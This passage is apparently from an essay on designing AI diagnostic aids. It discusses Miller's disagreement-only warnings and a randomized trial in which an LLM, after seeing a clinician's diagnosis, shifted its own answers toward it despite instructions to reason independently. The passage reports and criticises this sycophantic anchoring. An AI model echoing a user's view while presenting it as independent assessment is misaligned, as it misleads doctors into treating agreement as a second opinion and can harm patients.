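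Miller lists a compromise in which the user explores freely and chooses an answer, and the system shows its most likely answers only if its predictions strongly conflict with that choice. The doctor would keep control of her investigation, but she would see a warning if she settled on Lyme disease and the model rated it very unlikely. Like any display that appears only on disagreement, it would miss mistakes that she and the model share.

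With an LLM, the user's choice can also affect the evidence she gets. A weight-of-evidence calculation gives the same result whichever diagnosis the doctor favours, but an LLM that has seen her answer may shift its own towards it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had clinicians and an LLM each assess cases, and the LLM then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The researchers had told the LLM to reason independently. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a later check of 58 cases found that the LLM's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of cases when the clinician answered first, but in only 3% when the LLM answered first.

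Everett and colleagues report that diagnostic accuracy was 82% when the clinician went first and 85% when the LLM did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. But a doctor who names Lyme disease and then reads an LLM's argument for it can't treat the agreement as a second opinion. A designer could have the LLM record its assessment of every likely diagnosis before the doctor names one, then show her the assessment of any diagnosis she asks about.
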